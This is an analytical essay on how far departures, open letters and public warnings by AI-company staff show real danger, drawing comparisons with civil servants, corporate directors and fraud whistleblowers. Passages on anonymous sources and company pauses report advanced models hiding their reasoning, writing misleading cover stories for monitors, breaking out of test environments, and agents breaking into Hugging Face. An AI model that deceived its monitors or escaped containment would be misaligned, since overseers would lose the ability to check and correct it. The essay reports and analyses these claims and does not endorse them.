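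The example also assumes that people's errors are independent, but colleagues read the same papers, see the same test results and talk to each other. Suppose a persuasive but mistaken memo circulates in the company and raises everyone's alarm by 1. We should then expect 23 people to leave when the danger is low, the same number as when it is high. If the memo were falsely reassuring instead, only one or two people would leave a company where the danger was high.

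*A potential problem with group epistemics*, a post on a personal blog, describes how groups double-count evidence when they try to work out whether a claim about AGI is true. People use their colleagues' beliefs as evidence, but forget that those beliefs rest partly on evidence they have already counted themselves. Ten alarmed researchers who all read the same report may feel that they have ten reasons to worry when they have only one.

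One departure can also encourage another. Chughtai made his warning public six days after Coxon's post, which had just drawn a large audience. He may have been planning it for months, but if the response to Coxon prompted him, the two warnings are not independent signs that alarm is widespread. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures from OpenAI in 2024 were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". That makes them more informative than a walkout organised by one person, though most of those people had lived through the same events at the same company.

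Some OpenAI staff were alarmed before the company hired them. OpenAI had employed AGI safety researchers since it was founded, and people who choose that job tend to think that AGI could be dangerous. In 2024, critics said that the whole field was too worried. According to Goldman, they included Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The critics also said that organisations with ties to effective altruism, a movement unusually concerned about human extinction, funded much of the research on extreme risks.

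If recruitment adds 1 to the alarm of everyone in the team of 20, the chance that someone leaves is 37% when the danger is low and 97% when it is high, so the likelihood ratio falls from 14 to 2.6. Departures from a safety team are worth noticing because the team is small and well informed, but an outsider should compare them with how such a team would normally behave. Most members already considered AI dangerous when they were hired, so they have to learn something more before they leave.

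### Should the person who resigns worry about this?

An alarmed employee might reasonably wonder why hundreds of colleagues who have seen much the same evidence are staying. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar question to anyone who could act alone. She should ask how far she would trust her estimate of the action's value if no one else favoured acting, because her decision makes a difference only in that case. In one of their calculations, if only one person can act, she should do so whenever she thinks the action would do any good. If two people can act, each should require an estimated value above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

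Bostrom and his colleagues also recognised a strong objection to this rule. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do more harm than good, so by this rule Ellsberg should have kept quiet. Bostrom and his colleagues suggested that the imaginary ballot could include outsiders, who might have supported him. They also accepted that where other pressures strongly discourage people from acting alone, the unilateralist's curse might bring the amount of such action closer to the right level.

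Employees at AI companies seem to have reasons to stay silent even when they think the public should hear a warning, including their shares, their friends and their confidentiality obligations. For an employee deciding whether to speak, her colleagues' silence is therefore much weaker evidence of disagreement than their votes would be, since some of them may agree with her but be unwilling to accept the consequences of speaking. She should allow for the possibility that she is unusually pessimistic, but she needn't assume that everyone who stays disagrees with her.

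The curse is also a smaller problem when the action is only a warning, because the public can decide that a warning is wrong, while a scientist who publishes the recipe for a weapon can't take it back. Outsiders can correct for the curse by considering how many people could have spoken.

### The alarmed people outsiders do not hear from

Hirschman explained why some of the most worried people might never leave. A parent who moves her child to another school escapes the old one, but resigning from an AI company doesn't protect a researcher from a catastrophe she expects AI to cause. The worse she thinks things are getting, the more she may feel she has to stay and prevent the catastrophe.

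Cameron and de Figueiredo's *Quitting in Protest* (2020) presents a formal model of this choice for American civil servants. A president imposes a policy that an official dislikes. If she stays, she has to help carry it out. If she quits, the policy still goes ahead, and she keeps what the paper calls "clean hands" but gives up any influence over future policy. An election follows, which may bring in a president she prefers.

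In their model, moderates are the officials most likely to quit. Officials with extreme views have more to gain from waiting, because a friendlier president might let them do something they care about enormously. After several changes of government, only extremists and people who don't care about policy remain in the agencies.

If AI companies worked like this, the most alarmed researchers would stay and the moderately alarmed would resign. But the evidence on real officials that Cameron and de Figueiredo cite fits the simple threshold argument better. When the presidency changes party, departures rise most at the highest levels and among officials whose views differ most from the new president's. Their model explains why an extremist might stay, but it doesn't establish that most do.

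An AI company also has no elections, so an alarmed employee who waits must be hoping for something else, such as new leaders or government regulation. OpenAI nearly changed leaders in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days, and the three board members most concerned with AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo had already been thinking of leaving, and he told Goldman that this "sort of sealed the deal". Waiting no longer seemed worthwhile because the event had changed his view of how much good he could do at OpenAI, though perhaps not his view of AI.

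Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, collected the advice that commentators gave to American officials after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Many of these commentators were alarmed about him but disagreed about whether to serve. Some thought decent people had a duty to serve so that they could restrain him, and others thought serving would make his government look respectable. Eliot Cohen, who had worked at the State Department, told young conservatives to take jobs in the administration and keep a signed, undated letter of resignation in their desks, but he withdrew the advice five days later.

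Cohen now thought that anyone who served would run a high risk of compromising their integrity and reputation, because they would probably have to make excuses for inexcusable things. A lawyer who had worked in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division under George W. Bush worried instead that trying to pursue justice from the inside could prove futile. Clark calls an official's space to resist or soften a bad policy her "operational maneuvering room". An employee with plenty of it may stay in the job despite a level of alarm that would lead a colleague with none to resign.

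After OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, several of Kokotajlo's friends who stayed at the company apparently moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. They may have been as worried as he was. If so, an outsider who assumed that everyone who stayed was content would have underestimated the staff's concern.

This weakens the worked example. If a tenth of the people above the threshold stay to do safety work when the danger is low, and half do so when it is high, the expected number of departures from a company of 1,000 becomes 1.2 in the first case and 11 in the second. An outsider could still tell the two situations apart, but would underestimate the staff's alarm if he assumed that nobody stayed for this reason.

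Some people are so alarmed that they never join an AI company. If everyone whose alarm is above 2 refuses to apply, this excludes about 2% of potential employees when the danger is low and 16% when it is high. In the high-danger case, the average alarm of those who remain available is 0.71 instead of 1. Outsiders can count resignations, but nobody knows how many people declined to join because they thought the work was too dangerous.

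People who join despite the risks have judged the job worth doing, so they must change their minds about something before they resign. Zarkesh and Coxon both joined Anthropic for safety-related reasons. Their departures show which way their judgements moved, and an outsider might learn more from asking what changed their minds than how frightened they were when they left.

Listening only to current employees makes a group seem less alarmed than it was before people resigned. In the company of 1,000, this bias is small. If the danger is high and everyone whose alarm is above 3 leaves, the average alarm of those who remain is 0.94, compared with 1 for the whole company. The bias can be much larger in a small team that loses many people. If the 14 most alarmed members leave a team of 30, the average alarm of the remaining 16 is about 0.75 lower than the whole team's was. A journalist who asked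 those 16 about safety might truthfully report that the company's experts were fairly relaxed.

Kokotajlo worried that the people who stayed would also influence each other. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on the incentives people face, so it wasn't surprising that AI companies decided it would be good for humanity if they won the race. His point also applies to those who leave, since a former employee who spends her time with other critics of AI companies will come to find certain views obvious too.

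### What people have counted

The best-known departure figure for an AI company is Kokotajlo's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. He said that only about 16 of roughly 30 remained, which makes about 14 departures, or 47%. He made this estimate from outside the company, four months after he had left, and used his own judgment about who counted as working on AGI safety. Goldman named ten of those who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and another co-founder, John Schulman. OpenAI told her that it was proud of its safety record, but the statement she quoted did not dispute the number.

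Losing 14 people out of 30 is far more than ordinary turnover would explain. If 15% of staff leave in a normal year, a group that size would lose four or five people, and this one lost 14 in months. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his belief that OpenAI was getting close to AGI and wasn't ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. Some may have left because OpenAI was giving their research less support, or because a rival offered them a better job.

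The number is better evidence about OpenAI than about the dangers of AI. Safety researchers at every company would presumably agree on many of the technical dangers, so if those dangers had driven people out, we would expect many to have left Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2024 too. Instead, some of the people who left OpenAI, such as Leike, went to Anthropic. They had lost confidence in OpenAI but were still willing to develop AI.

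Most of the 14 seem to have left without a prominent public warning. Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike are the best known of those who gave safety as their reason. If all three were in Kokotajlo's count and nobody else spoke, about a fifth gave a public reason and the rest left silently. The silent share may be lower, since former staff also signed the open letter that June, some of them anonymously. The contracts that forbade criticism until May 2024 probably increased the share who left silently.

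Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for OpenAI since, or for any other AI company. Such counts would be useful because silent departures may contain more information than public ones. In the company of 1,000, suppose people leave quietly when their alarm passes 2 and speak only if it passes 3. About 23 people leave over safety if the danger is low, and 159 if it is high. If another 10% of staff leave each year for ordinary reasons, total departures are about 120 in the first case and 243 in the second. A sudden doubling of turnover would therefore be a useful clue for outsiders, even if nobody who left spoke publicly.

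There is more information on American officials, but the denominators are just as unsatisfactory. Clark found that more than 100 federal officials resigned on principle during Trump's first term, many of them together with colleagues. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, counts 72 people who resigned publicly in the months after Trump's second term began. CREW included only officials who left after being asked to do something they believed was illegal or would violate their oath.

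The federal government employs more than two million civilians, so 100 protest resignations is about one for every 20,000 people. That rate understates how often officials resign over orders they object to, because most federal employees deliver mail, treat veterans or process forms, and never receive an order that troubles them. A fairer comparison would be with officials who received an order they thought was wrong, but nobody can count them, because those who obeyed had little reason to mention it.

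Departures of every kind are easier to count. Cameron and de Figueiredo cite a report that more than half of the career diplomats in the two highest ranks of the US Foreign Service had left by November 2017, within a year of Trump taking office. The figure doesn't show why they left. Senior diplomats are often near retirement, and several of the other officials whose departures the paper describes had served more than 30 years. To judge whether the number was unusual, an outsider would need to know how many senior diplomats leave in a typical first year of a presidency.

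In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the law professor Thomas Franck and the political scientist Edward Weisband studied American officials who disagreed profoundly with government policy. Some resigned and said why, while others kept quiet out of loyalty or ambition. Davis (2017), in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, quotes their conclusion that "ostracism, rather than respectability," was the probable reward for an official who put conscience first. The acceptable way to leave was to cite health or family and give no hint of a dispute. Davis concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that unhappy officials should leave this way.

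Where protest ends careers in this way, people must be far more alarmed to speak out than to leave, and most dissent will be silent. Each public protest is then stronger evidence of the speaker's alarm, but the number of protests is a worse guide to how many people agree. AI researchers have fared better than the officials. Leike criticised OpenAI and had a job at a competitor within two weeks, so a researcher with comparable prospects could speak out at a much lower level of alarm.

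## Warnings from people who stay

Most insiders who warn about AI have not resigned. They include anonymous sources, more than a thousand people who signed a letter in July 2026, and the chief executive of the company Coxon left. They give up less by speaking out than they would by leaving, and some give up nothing. But they still work with the newest models, whereas a former employee's knowledge starts to go out of date when she leaves. Outsiders therefore need a way to decide which of these warnings to believe.

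### When a free statement is worth hearing

Cheap talk is informative when speakers have little reason to mislead. Outsiders can't see an employee's motives, but they can ask whether her statement runs against her interest, whether she has a reputation to lose if it proves false, and whether others independently agree.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee is seriously alarmed. She announces that her company's AI is becoming dangerously powerful. Perhaps 60% of alarmed employees would say this, but so would 40% of calm ones, because it makes their shares sound valuable. The outsider should raise his estimate only to 60%. Suppose instead she says that her company doesn't know how to control what it is building. Perhaps 20% of alarmed employees would say that, but only 2% of calm ones, because it embarrasses their employer. The outsider should raise his estimate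 to 91%, even though neither statement costs her any money.

Many warnings can together be strong evidence even if each one is weak. On the same figures, if ten employees independently call the AI dangerously powerful, that is about 58 times as probable if they are all alarmed as if they are all calm. If nine of them are only repeating the tenth, the ratio is 1.5, the same as for one person.

An employee's reputation makes a warning more credible only if someone can check the claim. Colleagues can check whether a safety test failed, but not whether the chance of human extinction is 10%.

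### Anonymous sources

People who speak to journalists anonymously risk little if nobody identifies them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's listing, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that unreleased models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. The debates were about whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

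The sources also said that people inside had seen the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Researchers have long monitored AI models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. Someone who described this behavior under her own name might well break a confidentiality agreement, so anonymous sources can give details that most resignation letters lack.

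Readers can't examine the sources' records or motives, though Mills presumably could. Many of the more than two dozen sources probably discuss the same test results with each other, and a reporter looking into staff fears is likely to hear less from calm employees. But the complaint about executives harms the companies, so it is hard to dismiss as promotion. The debates are probably real, since so many people described them and neither company denied them in the replies that Mills quoted. How dangerous the models are is much less certain, because no outsider has seen the tests.

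### The July letter

Signing an open letter carries some risk, but less as the list grows, because a company can hardly punish hundreds of people for signing the same text. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison found 1,324 signatures soon afterwards, and KEYT, a Californian television station, later reported nearly 1,400.

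The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down together if necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

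Few people at Anthropic or OpenAI can have feared for their jobs when they signed the letter, since many signers were publicly agreeing with their own bosses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatures also weren't independent, because everyone endorsed the same text and could see who else had signed.

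*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the launch list, which includes 533 staff from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 people, withheld their names. Many of them worked at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed openly. They may have just valued their privacy, but some people apparently saw a drawback in being linked to a view even when their bosses shared it.

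Seventy signers added comments, and their views differ widely. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every future he could foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good. An outsider can learn from a signature alone that the signer wants slowing down to be an option, but very little about how frightened the signer is.

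Coxon and Chughtai both signed. Within seven weeks, both announced that they had left their companies and were warning the public, but in July nobody could have told them apart from the other signatories. Some of the other 1,132 may have been just as worried. Outsiders have stronger evidence of Coxon's concern because he later gave something up.

The letter may have mattered more for the signers. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that people at every lab, in China as well as the United States, can coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down. An employee who had thought she was the only worried person on her team could now look up her colleagues' names. That makes it easier for the next person to speak, but it also makes later warnings less independent of each other.

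### Executives' essays

Executives who publish essays sign a longer argument, which readers can compare with what their companies do next. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), an article that mocks these warnings, quotes him as writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He added that this did not mean halting training. On 22 November Pachocki called for "common limits" across the industry, which companies could exceed only if they understood well enough how their models behave.

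An executive's interests are large and hard for outsiders to judge. A leading company would clearly lose money by slowing down alone, but a limit on every company might protect its lead, so supporting a common limit goes only weakly against its interest. Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies is more informative, because outsiders can see whether the watchdogs arrive and what they are allowed to examine. Altman and Elon Musk agreed to the proposal, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting.

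Amodei also said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo (2026) concluded in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. That is roughly right about the danger, but they disagreed about what to do, particularly, according to Slashdot, about whether China and the United States could ever negotiate an alternative to the race.

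### Named employees

The replies to Coxon from current Anthropic staff were bolder than the letter. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, or by about 2036, which is later than Coxon's "end of the decade". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) includes a qualification, left out of many reports, that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves.

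Hubinger's more informative remark was about his employer, Anthropic. He thought the company was doing its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He leads Anthropic's alignment research, so he was partly describing his own work. Colleagues could have contradicted him if the remark were untrue, and he had little to gain by making it.

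Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, replied in a personal capacity. Nolan quotes him as saying that developers have no reliable way to align their models, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Marks was in a good position to know what senior colleagues think, and his remark counts against the idea that only excitable junior staff are worried. His remark is weaker evidence that senior people worry more because they know more. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to develop AI more safely, so the company's longest-serving staff may have been the most concerned from the start.

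Hubinger and Marks seem to have risked little, since Amodei publicly agreed with Coxon that same week. They may not have known he would, but their company's leaders had talked about catastrophic risk for years. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, probably took a bigger risk in July, when he wrote under his own name, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics," which he said make a catastrophe much more likely. Few people noticed, perhaps because he didn't give a percentage.

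Hubinger and Marks work at the same company and were answering the same post, so their warnings aren't fully independent. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, provides stronger corroboration. Hours before Coxon announced his resignation, Clark wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast. He can't have been copying Coxon, though both may have been reacting to the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that summer.

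The replies from inside Anthropic also helped Coxon. KEYT described him as relatively junior and reported that his post gained attention after Hubinger's response. Coxon, who was little known, had shown that he would make sacrifices for his beliefs, and Hubinger, a better-known expert, then vouched for some of them while giving up little himself.

### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

Companies that describe their products as dangerous are also claiming that the products work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, and OpenAI announced a similarly restricted model a week later. Kutuzov wondered in *Particularly dangerous* (2026) whether this was a skilful way of "warming up" the public before the companies sold shares. Axios reported that critics also say the warnings invite regulation that would benefit the dominant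 companies.

The timing strengthens the suspicion. Anthropic filed for its listing in June, the letter appeared in July, Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in September, and the shares began trading in November. Employees own shares too, so they would have had a financial reason to promote the technology without being ordered to.

The warnings could also be exaggerated without anyone lying. AI companies attract people who already expect AI to become enormously powerful, which makes the work seem both valuable and frightening. Their shares then give them a reason not to question that expectation. If this explanation is right, evidence of sincerity doesn't answer the objection. Amodei has faced this charge for years. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he replied that people can already verify some of his claims, while others depend on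 the future.

Marketing explains some warnings much better than others. "Our model is too dangerous to release" makes a good advertisement, but "we have no plan for controlling the next one" doesn't, because customers, insurers and regulators will ask why the company is building it. Marketing is also a poor explanation for employees telling Mills that their executives were out of touch, since that doesn't help sell shares.

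Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips AI companies depend on, calls the fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Nvidia also profits when investors believe that AI is powerful, so if frightening people were good advertising, we might expect him to do it too. But he may think that fear leads to regulation, which would reduce demand for his chips.

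Anthropic also listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells them shares. This is weak evidence of concern, because companies tend to list every danger their lawyers can think of, since shareholders may sue over one left out. Still, it does suggest that the lawyers thought the risk worth mentioning, which they wouldn't have if it were only an advertising slogan.

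IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price on the day Mills published her article. Marketing is meant to have the opposite effect, but shares fall for many reasons, so the drop doesn't settle whether the warnings were marketing.

The companies' best reply is that they have slowed down even when it put them at a disadvantage, which is a costly signal in the same sense as a resignation. Nolan reported that both took steps to pause training after their models broke out of test environments. When OpenAI released its Astra model, it limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that it may hold back "even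 when it costs us".

Some of the delays were not voluntary, though, so they don't show what the companies believe. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials objected to its capabilities.

Holding back a model is also not always a sacrifice. In August Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release, but it explained that it routinely trains experimental models it never means to sell (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). According to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. The pauses show that the companies will give up some weeks of progress for safety, or at least to avoid another embarrassing incident,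 but not that they would stop competing.

### The case for staying

Marks explained his choice: "I hope my work will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes." Other safety staff gave similar reasons when they signed the July letter. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, described safety teams sprinting to prevent new risks every few months, which suggests he thinks someone has to do this work. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". That problem is hard to study from outside.

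Staying also preserves influence, because employees can threaten to leave. Someone who has already resigned can embarrass her old company but can no longer make that threat. A group of alarmed employees who threatened to leave today could probably delay a project. But a researcher who had recently left an AI company told CNN that staff may soon lose much of their bargaining power, because companies will be able to replace many of them with AI. Threatening to leave might achieve little in a few years, so employees who want to use their influence have reason to do it soon.

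Critics usually accuse these people of profiting from what they fear. Coxon anticipated the question of why anyone would keep building something that might kill everyone. He answered, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Marks was more open about money, attributing the race to both commercial incentives and fear of less responsible competitors.

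The problem with the argument from competition is that every company can use it at once. If staff at each of four laboratories believe the other three are more careless, all four will race and each employee will think her part is justified, even though at least three of the four groups must be wrong about being the most careful. The July letter was an attempt to escape this situation. A person can consistently work at an AI company and want all of them to slow down together, just as someone can fish in an overfished sea while campaigning for a quota.

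It is harder to say whether alarmed employees who stay reduce the danger. If a worried safety researcher leaves, the company may replace her with someone less worried, and its models may become less safe. But if she stays, her work may help the company sell more capable models sooner. The answer probably depends on the job. The case for staying is stronger for Hubinger, who works on alignment, than for someone who makes models more powerful and privately wishes the company wouldn't.

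Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, contrasted Coxon, who decided the argument from competition wasn't good enough, with Hubinger, who decided it was and said openly how bad the problem remained. This doesn't show that Coxon was more alarmed. An employee may stay because she sincerely believes she can help or because she mainly wants her shares, and she can give the same explanation in either case.

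Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, tried to show that his fear was sincere. He wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and promised that the fear was "not galaxy brained marketing". He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade, so he gives up nothing by saying he would take it. An employee who wants to prove her sincerity could give away some of her shares while staying in her job, or publicly repeat a criticism that her managers would rather not hear.

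### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws make it less risky for employees to speak out by forbidding employers to punish them for certain reports. Traditional laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. The current and former staff who signed the June 2024 letter complained that this gave them little protection, because few laws regulated the risks they were worried about.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, partly fixes this. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish a covered employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company has broken the act. The same protection covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines catastrophic risk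 in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Hubinger would probably qualify, but Coxon, who trained models, probably wouldn't have for most of his career. The act doesn't protect employees for posting on X or talking to a journalist. The danger also has to be specific, so an employee who has watched a model evade its controls has something to report, but one who thinks the whole AI race is reckless probably doesn't.

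In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors in any role who told regulators, Congress or their own managers about a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to make staff give up these rights. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

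In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. European rules offer more protection for going public, and can cover someone who speaks to the press if the authorities have failed to act or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or obvious danger. But her report must still concern a breach of EU rules or conduct that defeats their purpose, so the directive largely excludes reports about risks that a company takes lawfully. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, while most of the staff in this debate work in California.

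Legal protection, like repaying people who resign, lets more employees speak but makes each report weaker evidence of alarm. Most of these reports go to officials or managers in confidence, so outsiders won't see them. But starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual anonymized summary of employees' reports. The summary could give the public a rough count of worried safety staff that doesn't depend on who can afford to resign.

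## How well resignations have predicted trouble in other fields

Nobody can yet say whether the people who left AI companies were right about their largest claims. Coxon, for example, warned in 2026 of a catastrophe that could come by the end of the decade. Other fields have a longer record. Company directors, employees of fraudulent firms and nuclear engineers have left or spoken up over dangers that outsiders couldn't see, and in many of these cases we know what happened next.

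### When company directors leave unexpectedly

Independent directors sit on a company's board but don't work for the company. They oversee its managers on behalf of the shareholders and see information that the public doesn't. If they tend to leave when they expect trouble, their departures should predict it.

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz followed 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010 for *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2017). Independent directors left these companies' boards 7,154 times. Many of the departures were routine, since most large companies make directors retire in their early seventies, so the researchers had to identify the unexpected ones.

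The study used a statistical model to estimate each director's chance of staying another year from their age, other jobs, meeting attendance and the company's recent performance. It counted a departure as a surprise if the model had given the director more than a 75% chance of staying, and about 30% of departures qualified. The model had to include recent performance because boards sometimes push directors out after a bad year, and such a departure is a response to past trouble. A cruder rule, which counted everyone who left before age 70, gave weaker results in the same direction.

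In the 12 months after unexpectedly losing a director, companies had share returns about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a month lower than companies that lost none. Several kinds of trouble also became more likely.

| Event in the following year | Average chance | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of published accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
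| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Expected departures predicted none of this, and surprising ones predicted it only weakly. A surprising departure should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of trouble from about 19% to 22% if he knows nothing else about the company, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2. That effect is detectable across thousands of companies, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

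A departure could also cause the trouble, if the company loses a good overseer and can't replace her quickly. To test this, the researchers looked at 124 directors who died in office, since a death leaves a seat empty whether or not the director foresaw trouble. Profits didn't fall noticeably after the deaths, and the bad events taken together didn't become noticeably more common, so directors who leave probably do so because they see trouble ahead. But with so few deaths, the test could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers couldn't rule out that departures cause extreme falls in the share price.

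Directors have selfish reasons to leave a troubled company early. Directors of a company accused of fraud tend to lose their seats on other boards, and a crisis means many more meetings for the same pay. Resigning before the bad news may therefore leave them better off overall. Their resignations are still informative, as an insider's share sales are, because they are acting on knowledge that other people lack. Likewise, a researcher's quiet move from one AI company to another may be evidence about the company she left, even if the move made her richer.

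### Directors who explain why they left

Few directors leave with a public complaint. Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 361 departures that companies announced on days without other important news, and found only two surprise departures in which the director cited a disagreement with management. Most of the other directors gave no reason or said they had too many commitments. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, by Eckstein and Granov, counted 3,825 resignations from the boards of America's largest listed companies between 2016 and 2024, and found that the companies disclosed a disagreement in four of them.

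Directors who complain risk a reputation as troublemakers, and two Delaware court decisions in 2013 left them unsure whether they could be personally liable for walking out of a troubled company. Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022 without citing any disagreement, but news reports later described his objections to the company's plans for virtual reality. Eckstein and Granov found that directors' rare protests often came after the conflict was already public, so shareholders learned little from them.

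The official reasons can be misleading too. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* that directors' concern for their own reputations may conflict with shareholders' interests. According to a Fordham summary, *Benjamin Segal studies independent directors*, departing directors tend to give harmless reasons that nobody can verify, and they are more likely to resign when the company is about to perform badly. A reason such as "other commitments" should therefore give outsiders little reassurance, whether the person leaving is a director or an AI researcher.

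Company directors who complain when they resign seem to have had good reason to. In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) studied 52 press announcements of resignations between 1990 and 2003. In half of them, the director cited health, family or lack of time. The other half involved conflict, such as uncooperative managers or an investigation by regulators. Directors in the conflict group were more often finance professionals who sat on the committees that oversee accounts and pay, so they were well placed to know of problems. Their companies' accounts showed signs that managers had been inflating earnings, and the share price fell by 3.1% on average over the three days around the announcement. It didn't fall when directors said they were busy.

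The group is small, and it includes about seven announcements that gave no reason, which the researchers classed as conflict because investors reacted badly to them. Even so, we would expect this pattern if most of the critics were right.

Over the six months after these resignations, though, the companies' shares did better than the market, and the companies changed their managers more often. Dewally and Peck think the public criticism pushed the boards to act. If so, counting disasters is a poor way to judge warnings, because the most useful warnings prevent the disasters they describe. If AI companies tighten their controls in response to people like Coxon and no catastrophe follows, an outsider won't be able to tell whether the warnings were mistaken or effective. It would be better to ask what was true at the company when the person left, as researchers could do for the directors by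 using the accounts.

### Employees who expose fraud

Employees know more about fraud than directors do, since few frauds are possible without several employees knowing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposes it in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in a journal in 2010). They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed against American companies between 1996 and 2004, and kept those against domestic companies with assets of at least $750 million. They discarded cases that judges dismissed, cases that settled for less than $3 million, and several other types of doubtful claims. This left 216 frauds, including Enron and WorldCom, which the study treats as alleged because nearly all such cases settle without any admission of guilt.

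The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who had set off the revelation. Sherron Watkins is famous as the Enron whistleblower, but they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal because the scandal was already emerging when her warnings became public.

Among frauds that didn't come out through the company's own management or board, employees revealed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors revealed about 10% and the main financial regulator 7%. Of the 27 employees, 10 hid their identity. Of the 17 who used their names, 14 said that the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their jobs. Many said they wouldn't do it again.

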